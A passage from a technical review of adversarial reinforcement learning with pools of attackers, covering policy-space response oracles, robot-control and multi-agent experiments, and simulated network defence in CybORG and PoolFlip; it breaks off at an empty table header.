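Bighashdel and colleagues note in their survey that a designer can also skip the table by giving every attacker equal weight. This avoids the simulations but brings back the problem of duplicates.

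Adding policies can also make the chosen mixture worse. Suppose policy A loses by at most 0.1 to any opponent. Its best response, B, beats it by 0.1 but loses by 1 to a third policy, C. When the pool contains only A and B, the equilibrium of the game restricted to these two puts all its weight on B, and exploitability rises from 0.1 to 1. Bighashdel and colleagues report that in the worst case, exploitability can keep rising until the last round, when the procedure reaches the equilibrium of the full game.

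Adding policies cannot make the pool itself worse in this way. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool's policies can achieve, and it cannot rise because the old mixtures remain available. In the example, it stays at or below 0.1 because the first policy is still in the pool. A training algorithm can still choose a bad mixture.

The number of additions the procedure needs depends on which policies it adds. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoffs of policies already in the pool, there is a game with N strategies in which the procedure either fails to reach an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. The paper also proves that in some of these games, a rule that uses more information needs at most S +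 2 additions, where S is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses. If such a game has 100 strategies and its equilibrium uses three, this means at most five additions instead of 99.

The better-informed rule requires payoffs from the whole game, so it is unusable on large problems. Zhang, Yang and colleagues approximate it by training several candidate policies in each round, estimating the population exploitability that each would produce, and keeping the candidate with the lowest estimate. This requires more training per addition, but the pool needs fewer additions.

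### How the structure of the game sets the pool size

The number of opponents that training needs also depends on how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of about that skill. The top is wide in the middle because many mediocre strategies beat some rivals and lose to others, and it narrows at the ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

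Czarnecki and colleagues use a simplified model in which strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a pool of fixed size and repeatedly replaces a member with a new strategy that beats the whole pool. They prove that this process converges to the best strategy if the pool is at least as large as the largest layer. Once the pool's best member is above the largest layer, the pool need only be as large as that member's layer.

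Rock, paper and scissors can serve as one layer. If the pool contains only rock and paper, and a new strategy has to beat the pool on average, paper qualifies because it beats rock and draws with itself. Training can therefore add a second paper without making progress. If the pool contains all three shapes, each shape averages exactly 0 against the pool, and only a strategy from a higher layer can do better.

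Real games don't divide neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They find an equilibrium of the whole game, take the strategies it uses as the strongest cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. If a pool contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool must belong to a stronger cluster.

They tested the idea on games including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of Go, with about 1,000 computer players for each game. They started with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Training went in cycles when the pool was small, but above a critical pool size it reached the strongest player in almost every game. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), a similar experiment based on records of human games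 converged when the pool started with at least 50 strategies. The clusters in those records were never much larger than 50, which fits the theory.

Some games don't follow this pattern. No pool size prevented cycling in the Disc game, an artificial game built from cycles. In a game where the stronger player always wins, a single opponent was enough. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide soldiers among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play improves, so a stronger player needs more opponents rather than fewer.

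The theory suggests that the right pool size changes during training. A pool of mediocre policies has to cover many styles, but a pool that starts with skilled policies, such as ones trained to imitate experts, may need only a few. Designers can't calculate the right size from the theory, because they would have to search the entire game to measure its widest layer. The experimental results also depend on which players the researchers sampled, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviourally different strategies, too many to test them all.

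Applying these results to defenders and attackers requires further assumptions. Czarnecki and colleagues study zero-sum games in which both players have the same options. They handle unequal roles by having each player play both roles in turn, so a strategy for the wind game would combine a way of walking with a choice of wind. This doesn't cover general-sum games, such as network defence with a penalty for shutting services down. Nobody has shown that the robot-control games have the shape of a spinning top either, and Vinitsky and colleagues list this as an open question.

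### Whether resistance carries over to other attackers

A defender trained against a pool will resist other attackers if the pool is an ε-cover. Every permitted attacker then has a close match in the pool, so

$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}h(\theta,\omega)\ \ge\ \min_i h(\theta,\omega_i)-\varepsilon .$$

If a pool is an ε-cover with ε = 1, a defender that scores at least 6 against every attacker in it scores at least 5 against every permitted attacker. This remains true after the defender trains on the pool, because each permitted attacker has a match in the pool against which any defender's score differs by at most ε. A random pool that satisfies Theorem 2 has a weaker guarantee, which applies only to a defender fixed before the pool was drawn. Training on that pool can produce a defender that does well against its attackers and badly against others.

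Learning attackers raise a further problem because the defender they adapt to keeps changing. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports that attack settings that work against one defence often fail against another. It therefore tests each agent against 1,296 attackers of one type, 600 of a second and 432 of a third. If attacks are specific to their target, a pool of attackers that works well against the defender halfway through training may miss the finished defender's weaknesses.

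A defender can also lose a skill that its current attackers no longer test. Bighashdel and colleagues trace this forgetting problem to research on co-evolution, where a trait may seem useless at one stage and become useful again later. Researchers in that field responded by keeping archives of earlier opponents. A pool of saved attackers serves the same purpose, but if every attacker in the pool keeps learning, they may all stop using an old attack at once.

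## Experiments on the number of attackers in robot control and team games

In theory, an extra attacker can help a defender, make no difference or do harm, depending on how well both sides learn. Vinitsky and colleagues held total experience constant in their comparison on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, which also included pools of five attackers and, for Hopper, up to eleven.

### From no attackers to eleven

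Each robot's actions ranged from −1 to 1, and the attacker could raise or lower each action by up to 0.25. The simulator limited the robot's action and the attacker's change separately. If it had limited their sum, the robot could have cancelled many attacks by keeping its actions at the limit.

Each training run had 700 rounds of 100,000 simulator steps, or 70 million in total. A single attacker learned from all of them, while each of three attackers learned from about 23 million and each of five from 14 million. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the training ten times for each number of attackers. They then removed the attackers and tested the robots on the eight new combinations of friction described earlier. One Hopper test, for example, multiplied the friction of the torso and leg by 1.3 and that of the floor, thigh and foot by 0.7. The table repeats the average returns given earlier and includes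 the results for five attackers.

| Robot | No attacker | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Going from three attackers to five helped only Half-Cheetah, and on Ant five did no better than one.

The main table and figures omit standard deviations because the tests differ so much in difficulty, but an appendix lists them for each test. On the Hopper test with the slippery floor, thigh and foot, robots trained with one attacker scored 1,170 ± 570 and those trained with three scored 2,210 ± 630. If these deviations are across the ten training runs, the standard error of the difference is about 270, so the gain of 1,040 is unlikely to be due to chance. Robots trained with five attackers scored 2,090 ± 920, which is indistinguishable from the score with three.

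On three of the Hopper tests, robots trained with three attackers scored only about 600. Robots trained with five did no better, and robots trained with none scored about 560, so training against these attackers hardly helped on those tests.

On Half-Cheetah, robots trained against five attackers scored higher than those trained against three in seven of the eight tests. However, none of the differences exceeds about 1.3 standard errors, and the same trained robots were used in all eight tests, so the results are not independent. The evidence that five attackers are better than one is stronger. On two of the tests, robots trained against five attackers scored 6,880 and those trained against one scored about 5,970, a difference of roughly two and a half standard errors.

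The Ant average combines four tests that the robot handled well with four that it nearly failed.

| Ant tests | No attacker | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier tests | 5,255 | 5,555 | 5,770 | 5,683 |
| Four harder tests | 563 | 850 | 773 | 725 |

Training against three attackers gave better results than training against one on the easier tests, where scores varied little. On the harder tests, training against one attacker gave the best average, but scores varied so much that the decline from one attacker to five may be due to chance. The small overall gain from a pool of attackers therefore came entirely from conditions the robot could already handle, which is disappointing for a method meant to prevent failures.

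Vinitsky and colleagues also trained Hopper with pools of up to eleven attackers, again with ten runs for each size. The average test return rose with each addition up to three attackers and tended to decline after that. They did not repeat this experiment on the other robots, and their graph has no error bars, so it is unclear how much of the decline is real. Half-Cheetah's scores were still rising at five attackers, so three is not the best number for every robot.

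Too little training for each attacker could explain the decline, since with eleven attackers each learned from only about 6.4 million steps. The tuning could also explain it. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the learning rate and one other setting separately for each number of attackers, using a single random seed for each candidate, so a lucky or unlucky choice for one number of attackers would look like an effect of the number itself.

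### Ten attackers, averaged or ranked

Dong and colleagues compared four ways of training Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2d: with no attacker, with one, with a pool of ten attackers whose effects the defender averages, and with a pool of ten from which the defender faces only the three most harmful. The attackers push on chosen points of the robot's body, as in Pinto and colleagues' original experiments.

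Each finished robot also went through a best-response test, which trained new attackers against it from ten random seeds. The table gives the robots' normalised returns against the most damaging attacker.

| Robot | No attacker | One | Ten, averaged | Ten, worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 ± 0.1 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
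| Walker2d | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

The averaged pool clearly beat a single attacker only on Hopper. Its gain on Half-Cheetah was 0.05, much smaller than the interval of ±0.36, and it had no gain on Walker2d. Training on the worst three of the ten attackers did better on every robot, although the intervals for Half-Cheetah still overlap.

These results came from experiments with a learning algorithm called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Vinitsky and colleagues used.

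| Robot, trained with PPO | One | Ten, averaged | Ten, worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.88 ± 0.009 | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 0.87 ± 0.24 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.39 | 0.51 ± 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 0.51 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.37 |

On Hopper, the averaged pool now did worse than a single attacker, and the worst-three method only matched the single attacker. Switching from TRPO to PPO while keeping one attacker gained 0.34, more than replacing one attacker with ten under either algorithm. Hopper had the best evidence that a pool helps, but the benefit there therefore depends on how well a single attacker and defender learn. This fits the theoretical result that a pool can help only by compensating for imperfect learning.

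Dong and colleagues never varied the pool size alone. Both pools had ten attackers, so the difference between them comes from how the training used the attackers. Going from one attacker to ten may also have changed how much training each attacker got. They list 500 rounds and a batch size of 4,000. If the batch size counts simulator steps, that is about two million steps in total, compared with 70 million for Vinitsky and colleagues. If the ten attackers also shared each batch, each learned from about 400 steps per round. The worst-three method also needs extra episodes to rank the attackers, and they do not report whether the other methods got the same total experience.

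Too little training might explain an odd result on Walker2d. With TRPO and no disturbance, the robot trained against the averaged pool scored only 0.43, while the robot trained without an attacker scored 0.85. With PPO, the robot trained against the averaged pool scored 0.90 without disturbance. The pool apparently kept the TRPO robot from learning to walk properly, so that robot's results are weak evidence about whether training against ten attackers helps.

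Another comparison on Hopper changed only which attackers learned in each round. The robot scored 0.63 ± 0.22 against the worst new attacker when all ten attackers learned, and 0.84 ± 0.14 when only the three most harmful did. The robot trained with all ten learning even did badly against the worst attacker from its own training pool. Leaving seven attackers unchanged each round may keep some older attacks in the pool while the others adapt, though Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

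### Teams in which some members turn hostile

In a team, several attackers can act at once. Phan and colleagues studied this in two grid games. In the first, teams of four or eight predators hunt prey, and a predator captures prey by reaching its square while a teammate is in sight. In the second, teams of four or sixteen robots move through a factory to complete tasks at different machines, and they can block one another on the narrow conveyor paths.

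Their method, RADAR, draws a new share of hostile members for each phase of training. They compared it in the factory with versions that fixed the share at none, half, or all but one. Each version had 20 training runs of 40,000 episodes. During testing, hostile agents from separate training runs replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the team. The score is the average achieved by the remaining defenders, so it does not fall merely because there are fewer of them.

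The best fixed share of attackers depended on team size. In the four-robot factory, training with no attackers did better on average than training with half the team as attackers. In the sixteen-robot factory, training with half was clearly better. One likely reason is that attackers in the small factory can block the entrance and keep the other robots out, which leaves the defenders little to learn from.

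When all but one team member was hostile during training, results improved fastest at first but then got steadily worse. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the attackers learning to stall the single remaining defender. M3DDPG, an earlier method in which each agent learns as if all its teammates were hostile, came last in every setting. Beyond some number of simultaneous attackers, no defence works, so the defenders stop getting useful practice.

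Drawing the share at random made it unnecessary to choose one, and RADAR came first or second in every factory test. Its worst score across all the tests was also higher than that of methods trained without attackers, except in the four-predator game, where several of them matched it. The drawback was slightly weaker cooperation with unfamiliar but friendly teammates in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the sixteen-robot factory, RADAR cooperated best.

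The way RADAR draws the share of hostile members may explain part of that drawback. The published formula rounds the number of hostile members up, so a team of four has one, two, three or four equally often. The whole team is therefore almost never friendly in training, and in a quarter of the phases it has no defenders at all. For a team of sixteen, only one phase in sixteen has no defenders. Phan and colleagues themselves attribute the drawback to the overhead of training additional hostile agents.

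Another experiment tested the random shares with a weaker learning method, in which every agent learns independently and cannot tell how much it contributed to the team's result. In the sixteen-robot factory with hostile members, this version still did better than the stronger method trained without attackers, so practice against hostile teammates mattered more there than the choice of learning method. However, the test attackers came from versions of RADAR, and none had trained against the finished teams.

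### A limit on the number of attacks

An attacker that interferes constantly can make a task impossible, so researchers can also limit how often it acts. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows an attacker to change at most K actions per episode across the whole team. Its method, ROMANCE, trains teams for battles in the game StarCraft II.

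At each step, the attacker either waits or picks a team member. The chosen member then takes the action that its own value estimates rate lowest. Because the attacks run out, an attacker that uses them all at the start may miss a moment when a single bad action would lose the battle. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues penalise the attacker for departing from a reference distribution p that strongly favours waiting. The attacker's best policy v under this penalty is

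$$v(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b}p(b)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}},$$

where a is the choice to wait or to attack a particular member, s is the state of the game together with the number of attacks left, Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that choice to the attacker, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose p gives waiting a probability of 0.95 and each of five members a probability of 0.01. The attacker is then as likely to attack a given member as to wait only if attacking that member is worth λ × ln 95, or about 4.55λ, more than waiting.

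ROMANCE keeps a pool of attackers, selected for how much damage they do and how much their behaviour differs. In each round, the team trains against a group drawn from this pool, and the attackers then evolve further. Yuan and colleagues report that the resulting teams were at least as robust as those trained with other methods, including when the limit on attacks differed from the one used in training. That test varied how much each attacker could do, not the size of the pool.

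*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) later tested ROMANCE's published teams against attackers that control one member for a whole battle. On one StarCraft map, teams of five units won 97% of battles with no attack, 23% against the mildest attacker and 5% against the most severe. Kazari and Dán acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because ROMANCE assumes a limited number of attacks. Still, the win rate fell sharply even against the mildest attacker, so practice against occasional interference gave these teams little protection from a member that stays hostile throughout.

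### Attackers sorted by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán have a method of their own, BATPAL, in which the attackers differ by design. They first train an ordinary cooperative team and freeze it as a reference. The severity of an attacker is the share of the possible damage that it does to this reference team:

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

V_max is the reference team's average return without an attack, V_min is its return under the worst possible attack on the same member, and V is its return against the attacker being measured. On the five-unit StarCraft map, V_max was set to 15.3 and V_min to 4, so an attacker that lowers the return to 10 has a severity of (15.3 − 10)/(15.3 − 4), or about 0.47.

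They divide the severities from 0 to 1 into K equal bands and train one attacker network for each. With four bands, the attacker in the example belongs to the second. Each attacker learns to damage the team in training as much as possible while keeping its severity against the reference team within its band. The defenders also train a network that estimates which teammate is hostile and how severe the attack is from their observations so far.

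Kazari and Dán prove that the bands keep the attackers apart. They measure the difference between two attackers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both choose every action with the same probabilities. If the defenders can observe the whole state of the game, the average divergence between attackers is at least

$$\frac{\left[(1-\gamma)(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\right]^{2}}{12}\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right),$$

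where γ is again the discount factor. The last factor is 1/3 for three bands, 1/2 for four and 3/5 for five, and it never reaches 1. Moving from four bands to five thus raises the guaranteed difference by a fifth, and no number of bands can double it. The guarantee concerns the attackers' behaviour, so it does not show that the defenders become more robust.

Kazari and Dán trained teams with three, four and five types of attacker in four games. Two were the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM, with teams of five and ten units. In Spread, three agents coordinate their movements, and in Foraging, five agents gather food. The table averages the results against four attackers: one that minimises the team's reward, two that also try to avoid detection by behaving normally, and one taken from an earlier method's training. StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others are rescaled rewards.

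| Attackers in training | Spread | Foraging | 2s3z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worst-case attacker | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Averaged pool | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Three types | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Four types | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Five types | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The first row is the earlier method, which Kazari and Dán describe as a special case of theirs with a single type. Its training included one of the four test attackers. The second row is their adaptation to teams of Vinitsky and colleagues' pool, in which every attacker simply tries to do the most damage.

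More types generally helped. Going from three to four improved 14 of the 16 results, and adding a fifth improved 11, left two unchanged and made three worse. The size of the gain varied a lot. On MMM, the five-type team was only slightly better than the three-type team. On 2s3z, three types did worse than a single attacker, but adding a fourth more than doubled the score. Kazari and Dán give no error bars for this comparison, so the jump could partly reflect one poor training run.

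The comparison also doesn't show that the extra types would help if the total amount of training were fixed. Only one attacker network learns at each update, so each added type leaves less practice for the others unless training lasts longer. Separately, Kazari and Dán counted the steps a team needed for its average reward over all types to reach 90% of the best reward without an attack. They expected this number to grow in proportion to the number of cases the team has to learn, including no attack, so four types would take a quarter more steps than three. The increase was close to that on 2s3z and well below it in the other three games.

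The averaged pool did no better than one worst-case attacker in two of the four games, and it did much worse in Spread. It scored only 0.57 there even without an attack, so its training may have gone wrong in the same way as the Walker2d robot's. On another StarCraft map, 11m, the averaged pool had a win rate of 49% against one of the test attackers, compared with 29% for BATPAL, so sorting attackers by severity does not always help.

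### The same number of attackers with different results

Kazari and Dán also changed parts of their method while keeping four types of attacker. The table shows each version's average score against three attackers it had not trained with.

| Version | Spread | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Attackers often leave their bands | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Four frozen attackers | 0.68 | 0.25 |
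| Defenders do not estimate the type | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Defenders learn the true type from the simulator | 0.74 | 0.38 |

On 2s3z, teams that had all trained against four kinds of attacker won between 25% and 58% of their battles. The team that trained against frozen attackers did worst, even though Kazari and Dán had trained those attackers with four different trade-offs between doing damage and escaping notice, and two of the three test attackers came from the same family. The frozen attackers could not respond as the team improved, whereas the full method's attackers kept learning.

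In the second version, the attackers kept learning but without PPO's limit on the size of each update. This let them drift far outside their bands, and the pool no longer contained the intended range of severities.

Much of the benefit on 2s3z also depended on the defenders estimating the attacker's type. Without this estimate, the team has to find one way of playing that copes with every type. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that their robots cannot identify an attacker from its earlier actions because they have no memory. They suggest adding this ability, which might let a robot gain more from a larger pool of attackers than theirs did. Giving the defenders the true type during training was less useful than letting them estimate it. Kazari and Dán explain that the type describes only the severity of an attack, so a team that relies on it can respond badly when an unfamiliar attacker does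 similar damage in another way.

Finally, they trained a ten-unit team on MMM to cope with three hostile members. A single attacker controlled all three during training. They then tested the team with two or three hostile members.

| Attack | Hostile members | BATPAL | Averaged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 64% | 40% |
| Avoids notice | 2 | 44% | 27% |
| Minimises the team's reward | 2 | 32% | 24% |
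| Mild | 3 | 28% | 14% |
| Avoids notice | 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Minimises the team's reward | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Adding a third hostile member more than halved BATPAL's win rate in every row, and neither team won against the most damaging attack. Training against such groups also becomes harder as they grow. A team of ten has ten possible lone attackers but 120 groups of three, and Kazari and Dán note that the defenders would have to explore all the combinations during training.

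## Attackers in simulated computer networks

Several well-known defensive agents for computer networks have trained against only two attackers, both scripted. Both come with CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE Challenge, a series of public competitions in automated network defence. Experiments with these two attackers show how a defender copes when the attacker changes, but give little evidence about the effect of adding more attackers. Other researchers have used larger pools of attackers and attackers that learn, mostly in much simpler games.

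### One episode in CybORG

The second CAGE Challenge simulates a company network of 13 machines. Five are employees' computers, three are enterprise servers, one belongs to the defender, and the other four form the operational network, which includes a critical server. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, show this network partway through an episode. The attacker has user-level access to one employee's computer and two enterprise servers, Enterprise0 and Enterprise2, but has not yet reached the operational network.

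An attacker gets this far by repeatedly scanning for machines, exploiting a weakness in one, and using that machine to find the next. To do serious damage from here, it has to break into the operational server, raise its access level there, and disrupt the server.

The defender takes one action per turn.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sleep | Nothing |
| Monitor | Looks for malicious activity across the whole network |
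| Analyse | Searches one machine for traces of an intruder |
| Remove | Deletes known malicious files from one machine |
| Restore | Returns one machine to a clean state and evicts the attacker, at a cost in points |
| Decoy | Sets up one of seven fake services on a machine |

The defender cannot see the attacker's actions directly. Its alerts miss some intrusions, and a third agent, which imitates ordinary employees, sets off false alarms. In the example, an exploit appears to be under way on Enterprise2. Restoring all three compromised machines would take three turns, during which the attacker would keep moving.

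Each turn, the defender loses points according to how much access the attacker has to each machine, so a perfect score is 0. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) list the organisers' results for some simple defenders and the results of their own entries. The table shows average scores for games of 30 and 100 turns against the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander.

| Defender | B-line, 30 turns | Meander, 30 turns | B-line, 100 turns | Meander, 100 turns |
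|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −218.7 | −39.3 | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |
| Only restores machines | −58.3 | −44.3 | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Organisers' trained defender | −8.8 | −7.3 | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Best entry by Wolk and colleagues | −3.4 | −6.5 | −11.5 | −19.5 |

In the short games against Meander, the defender that only restores machines did worse than the one that did nothing. The penalties for restoring machines presumably exceeded the points such a slow attacker could take in 30 turns.

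### B-line and Meander

The two attackers can take the same actions but use them in a different order. B-line heads straight for the operational server, while Meander takes over one part of the network at a time. An idle defender therefore loses more than five times as many points to B-line as to Meander in the first 30 turns, although the two attackers do similar damage by 100 turns.

How often a defender faces each attacker in training affects what it learns. One of Wolk and colleagues' defenders, which trained in stages and faced Meander much more often than B-line, scored −18.2 against Meander and −19.8 against B-line over 100 turns. A group of seven policies that trained with various mixtures of the two attackers and voted on each action scored −19.8 against Meander and −12.1 against B-line. The group was much better at stopping B-line and only slightly worse at stopping Meander.

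### Meeting an unfamiliar attacker

Ramamurthy and Dhir trained one defender against Meander alone and tested it on B-line, then trained another against B-line alone and tested it on Meander. They do not report how either defender scored against the attacker it had trained with, so readers cannot calculate how much the scores fell when the attacker changed. The closest comparison is with two defenders of a different design, from Cardiff University, each tested against the attacker it had trained with. The table also includes a version of Ramamurthy and Dhir's defender that trained against both attackers. Scores are for 100 turns, with standard deviations where Ramamurthy and Dhir give them.

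| Defender | Attackers in training | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurthy and Dhir | Meander | −15.93 ± 5.24 | Not reported |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir | B-line | Not reported | −20.76 ± 14.52 |
| Ramamurthy and Dhir, another version | Both | −41.78 ± 20.17 | −20.49 ± 10.48 |
| Cardiff University | Same as in the test | −13.23 ± 4.24 | −16.28 ± 3.82 |

The defenders that met an unfamiliar attacker scored 2.7 and 4.5 points worse than the Cardiff defenders. These gaps are only a rough guide to the attacker's effect, because the defenders also differed in design. Both still did far better than an idle defender, which would have lost about 1,000 points. The defender trained on B-line had more variable results, perhaps because B-line never attacked most of the network during training. Meander attacks nearly everything, so a defender trained against it has probably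 seen most of B-line's route.

The defender that trained against both attackers did much worse against B-line than the one that never trained against it. Adding a second attacker may not be the cause, because the two defenders also differ in how they learn to represent the network, but the result gives no evidence that it helped.

Wolk and colleagues tried a smaller change. Meander keeps a list of the machines it has broken into and never attacks them again, even after the defender has evicted it. They removed this rule to create RandomMeander, which wastes turns on machines it already controls but also returns to machines it has lost.

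| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 |
| Only restores machines | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| One trained policy | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Seven policies that vote | −19.8 | −26.3 |
| Trained in stages | −18.2 | −24.7 |
| One policy picks the action, another the machine | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The simple defenders lost fewer points to RandomMeander, which suggests it is a weaker attacker. But most of the trained defenders lost more, even though they had all practised against both B-line and Meander. They may have learned that a machine is safe once they have cleaned it, which is true against Meander but would not be against a real intruder. The exception was the defender that had done worst against Meander, and Wolk and colleagues suggest that it was less closely adapted to Meander's behaviour.

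The losses were modest in absolute terms, about seven points for the voting policies, and these defenders still did far better than the simple ones. But training against two attackers did not fully prepare them for a small change to one of those attackers.

### One specialist for each attacker

Foley, Hicks and colleagues won the first CAGE Challenge. According to Wolk and colleagues, the winning team trained one policy against the B-line attacker and another against the Meander attacker, then trained a third policy only to choose which of the two should control the defence. A team from Cardiff University won the second challenge with the same kind of design, scoring −54.57 in total. Wolk and colleagues' best entry, which combined the votes of 37 policies, came second with −57.14.

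Another result from Wolk and colleagues suggests that choosing between specialists is easy. They trained a defender that received no false alarms, missed no intrusions and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, almost the same as the Cardiff entry, which had none of these advantages. They had not tuned this defender carefully, so its score is not the best possible. But the Cardiff entry cannot have lost many points by mistaking one attacker for the other.

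The challenge therefore rewarded recognizing known attackers. Its final tests used the scripts that the teams had trained against, plus an attacker that did nothing, so a selector never faced a new method of attack. Against an unfamiliar attacker, it would still have to hand control to one of the two specialists. That could work if the new attacker resembled B-line or Meander, but the challenge did not test it.

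Recognising the attacker can still be part of a robust defence. Kazari and Dán's teams did better against unfamiliar attackers when they estimated how severe an attack was. Severity can be estimated for a new type of attacker too, whereas a defender that can only choose between "B-line" and "Meander" cannot label a third type correctly.

### Five scripted attackers in PoolFlip

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) used a larger pool in a much simpler game. The attacker and defender compete for a single resource, such as a password or a server. The game lasts 100 steps, and whoever controls the resource earns one point per step. Either side can spend two points to "flip" the resource, which takes control of it, or one point to check who controls it. Neither side notices a takeover until it checks or flips, just as a company may not notice that a password has been stolen.

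Their pool contains five scripted attackers:

- one flips every four steps;
- one flips several times in a row and then goes quiet;
- one becomes more likely to flip the longer it has waited;
- one checks every four steps and, if it has lost control, flips at its next scheduled turn;
- one also checks every four steps but flips immediately after finding that it has lost control.

Cadet and colleagues named their method Flip-PSRO after the policy-space response oracles described earlier, but in the main experiments it adds no new attackers. The defender trains for 200 rounds of 100 episodes against the five scripts, and the method changes only how often each one appears. One version draws them equally often. Two others favour attackers that prevent the defender from controlling the resource for a target share of the game, 50% or 70%. For comparison, Cadet and colleagues trained a defender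 against the five attackers one after another, then tested every defender on seven variants of the scripts with different timing.

| How the defender met the five attackers | Average against the five | Average against seven variants |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Equally often | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Weighted, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Weighted, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

All four defenders trained with the same pool, yet their scores against the variants ranged from 14.2 to 32.3. Mixing the attackers worked better than training on them in sequence. The best weighting is less clear, because the 70% target beat equal sampling on the training attackers but did worse on the variants. Cadet and colleagues average their results over 100 test episodes but do not report repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

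The defender that trained against the attackers in sequence had apparently learned a specific attack timing. It scored 21.9 against the attacker that flips every four steps and 36.8 against one that flips every eight, but −10.4 against one that flips every six. The six-step attacker is less aggressive than the four-step one, so its strength cannot explain the low score. Cadet and colleagues found that their own defenders also transferred best when the new interval was a multiple of four.

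The variants are a mild test because none uses a new method and six of the seven act less often than the scripts they came from, which probably makes them easier opponents. Cadet and colleagues also did not train an attacker against the finished defender, so they have no estimate of how exploitable it is.

They tried a growing pool of attackers by adding earlier versions of the defender to the five scripts. A saved defender can also play as an attacker because both sides have the same actions. The defender's performance against the scripts fell, though they give no figure. They explain that it was trying to beat its earlier versions, which had quickly settled on checking often and flipping after every loss.

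Crowding in the opponent pool may have contributed. The published algorithm adds one version of the same agent to the pool each round and, in this experiment, drew each opponent equally often. After 95 rounds, the five scripts would make up only 5% of the pool, and the other 95 opponents would be versions of that agent. Adding more opponents would then reduce practice against each script and add little variety.

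### Attackers that learn

Only some network simulators allow both the attacker and the defender to learn. Lanier and colleagues surveyed the simulators in current use and found that CybORG, CyGym and Cyberwheel do. In the standard version of CyberBattleSim, the defender follows fixed rules, so Kunz and colleagues had to add one that learns for their co-training experiments. Those experiments had only one attacker, so they don't show what effect a second would have.

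Wolk and colleagues mention two earlier projects in which defenders that did well against fixed attackers did worse against one that learned. In one of these, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained both sides against pools of earlier opponents but still had difficulty finding a defence that worked against a changing attacker.

Lanier and colleagues try to reduce the cost of filling PSRO's payoff table as both pools grow. Their method simulates a few pairings and predicts the rest with three small neural networks, which train on all the results so far. To choose the next pairing, it solves 32 randomly varied versions of the estimated game and gives each untested pairing the score

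$$\alpha(i,j)=\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij}.$$

Here p̃_i and q̃_j are the average probabilities with which the solutions use defender i and attacker j, adjusted so that neither is ever zero. The last term, σ̂_ij, measures how much the three networks' predictions of the result differ. If the solutions use one defender 40% of the time and one attacker 50% of the time, and σ̂_ij is 0.1, the score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. A pairing of two policies that each appear 5% of the time scores only 0.0015, even if σ̂_ij is 0.6. The method simulates the highest-scoring pairing 85% of the time and a randomly chosen one the other 15%.

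Lanier and colleagues first tested this on artificial games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each side had 21 strategies, and its pool grew from three to fourteen over twelve rounds.

| Game | Pairings simulated | Exploitability, first round | Exploitability, last round | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
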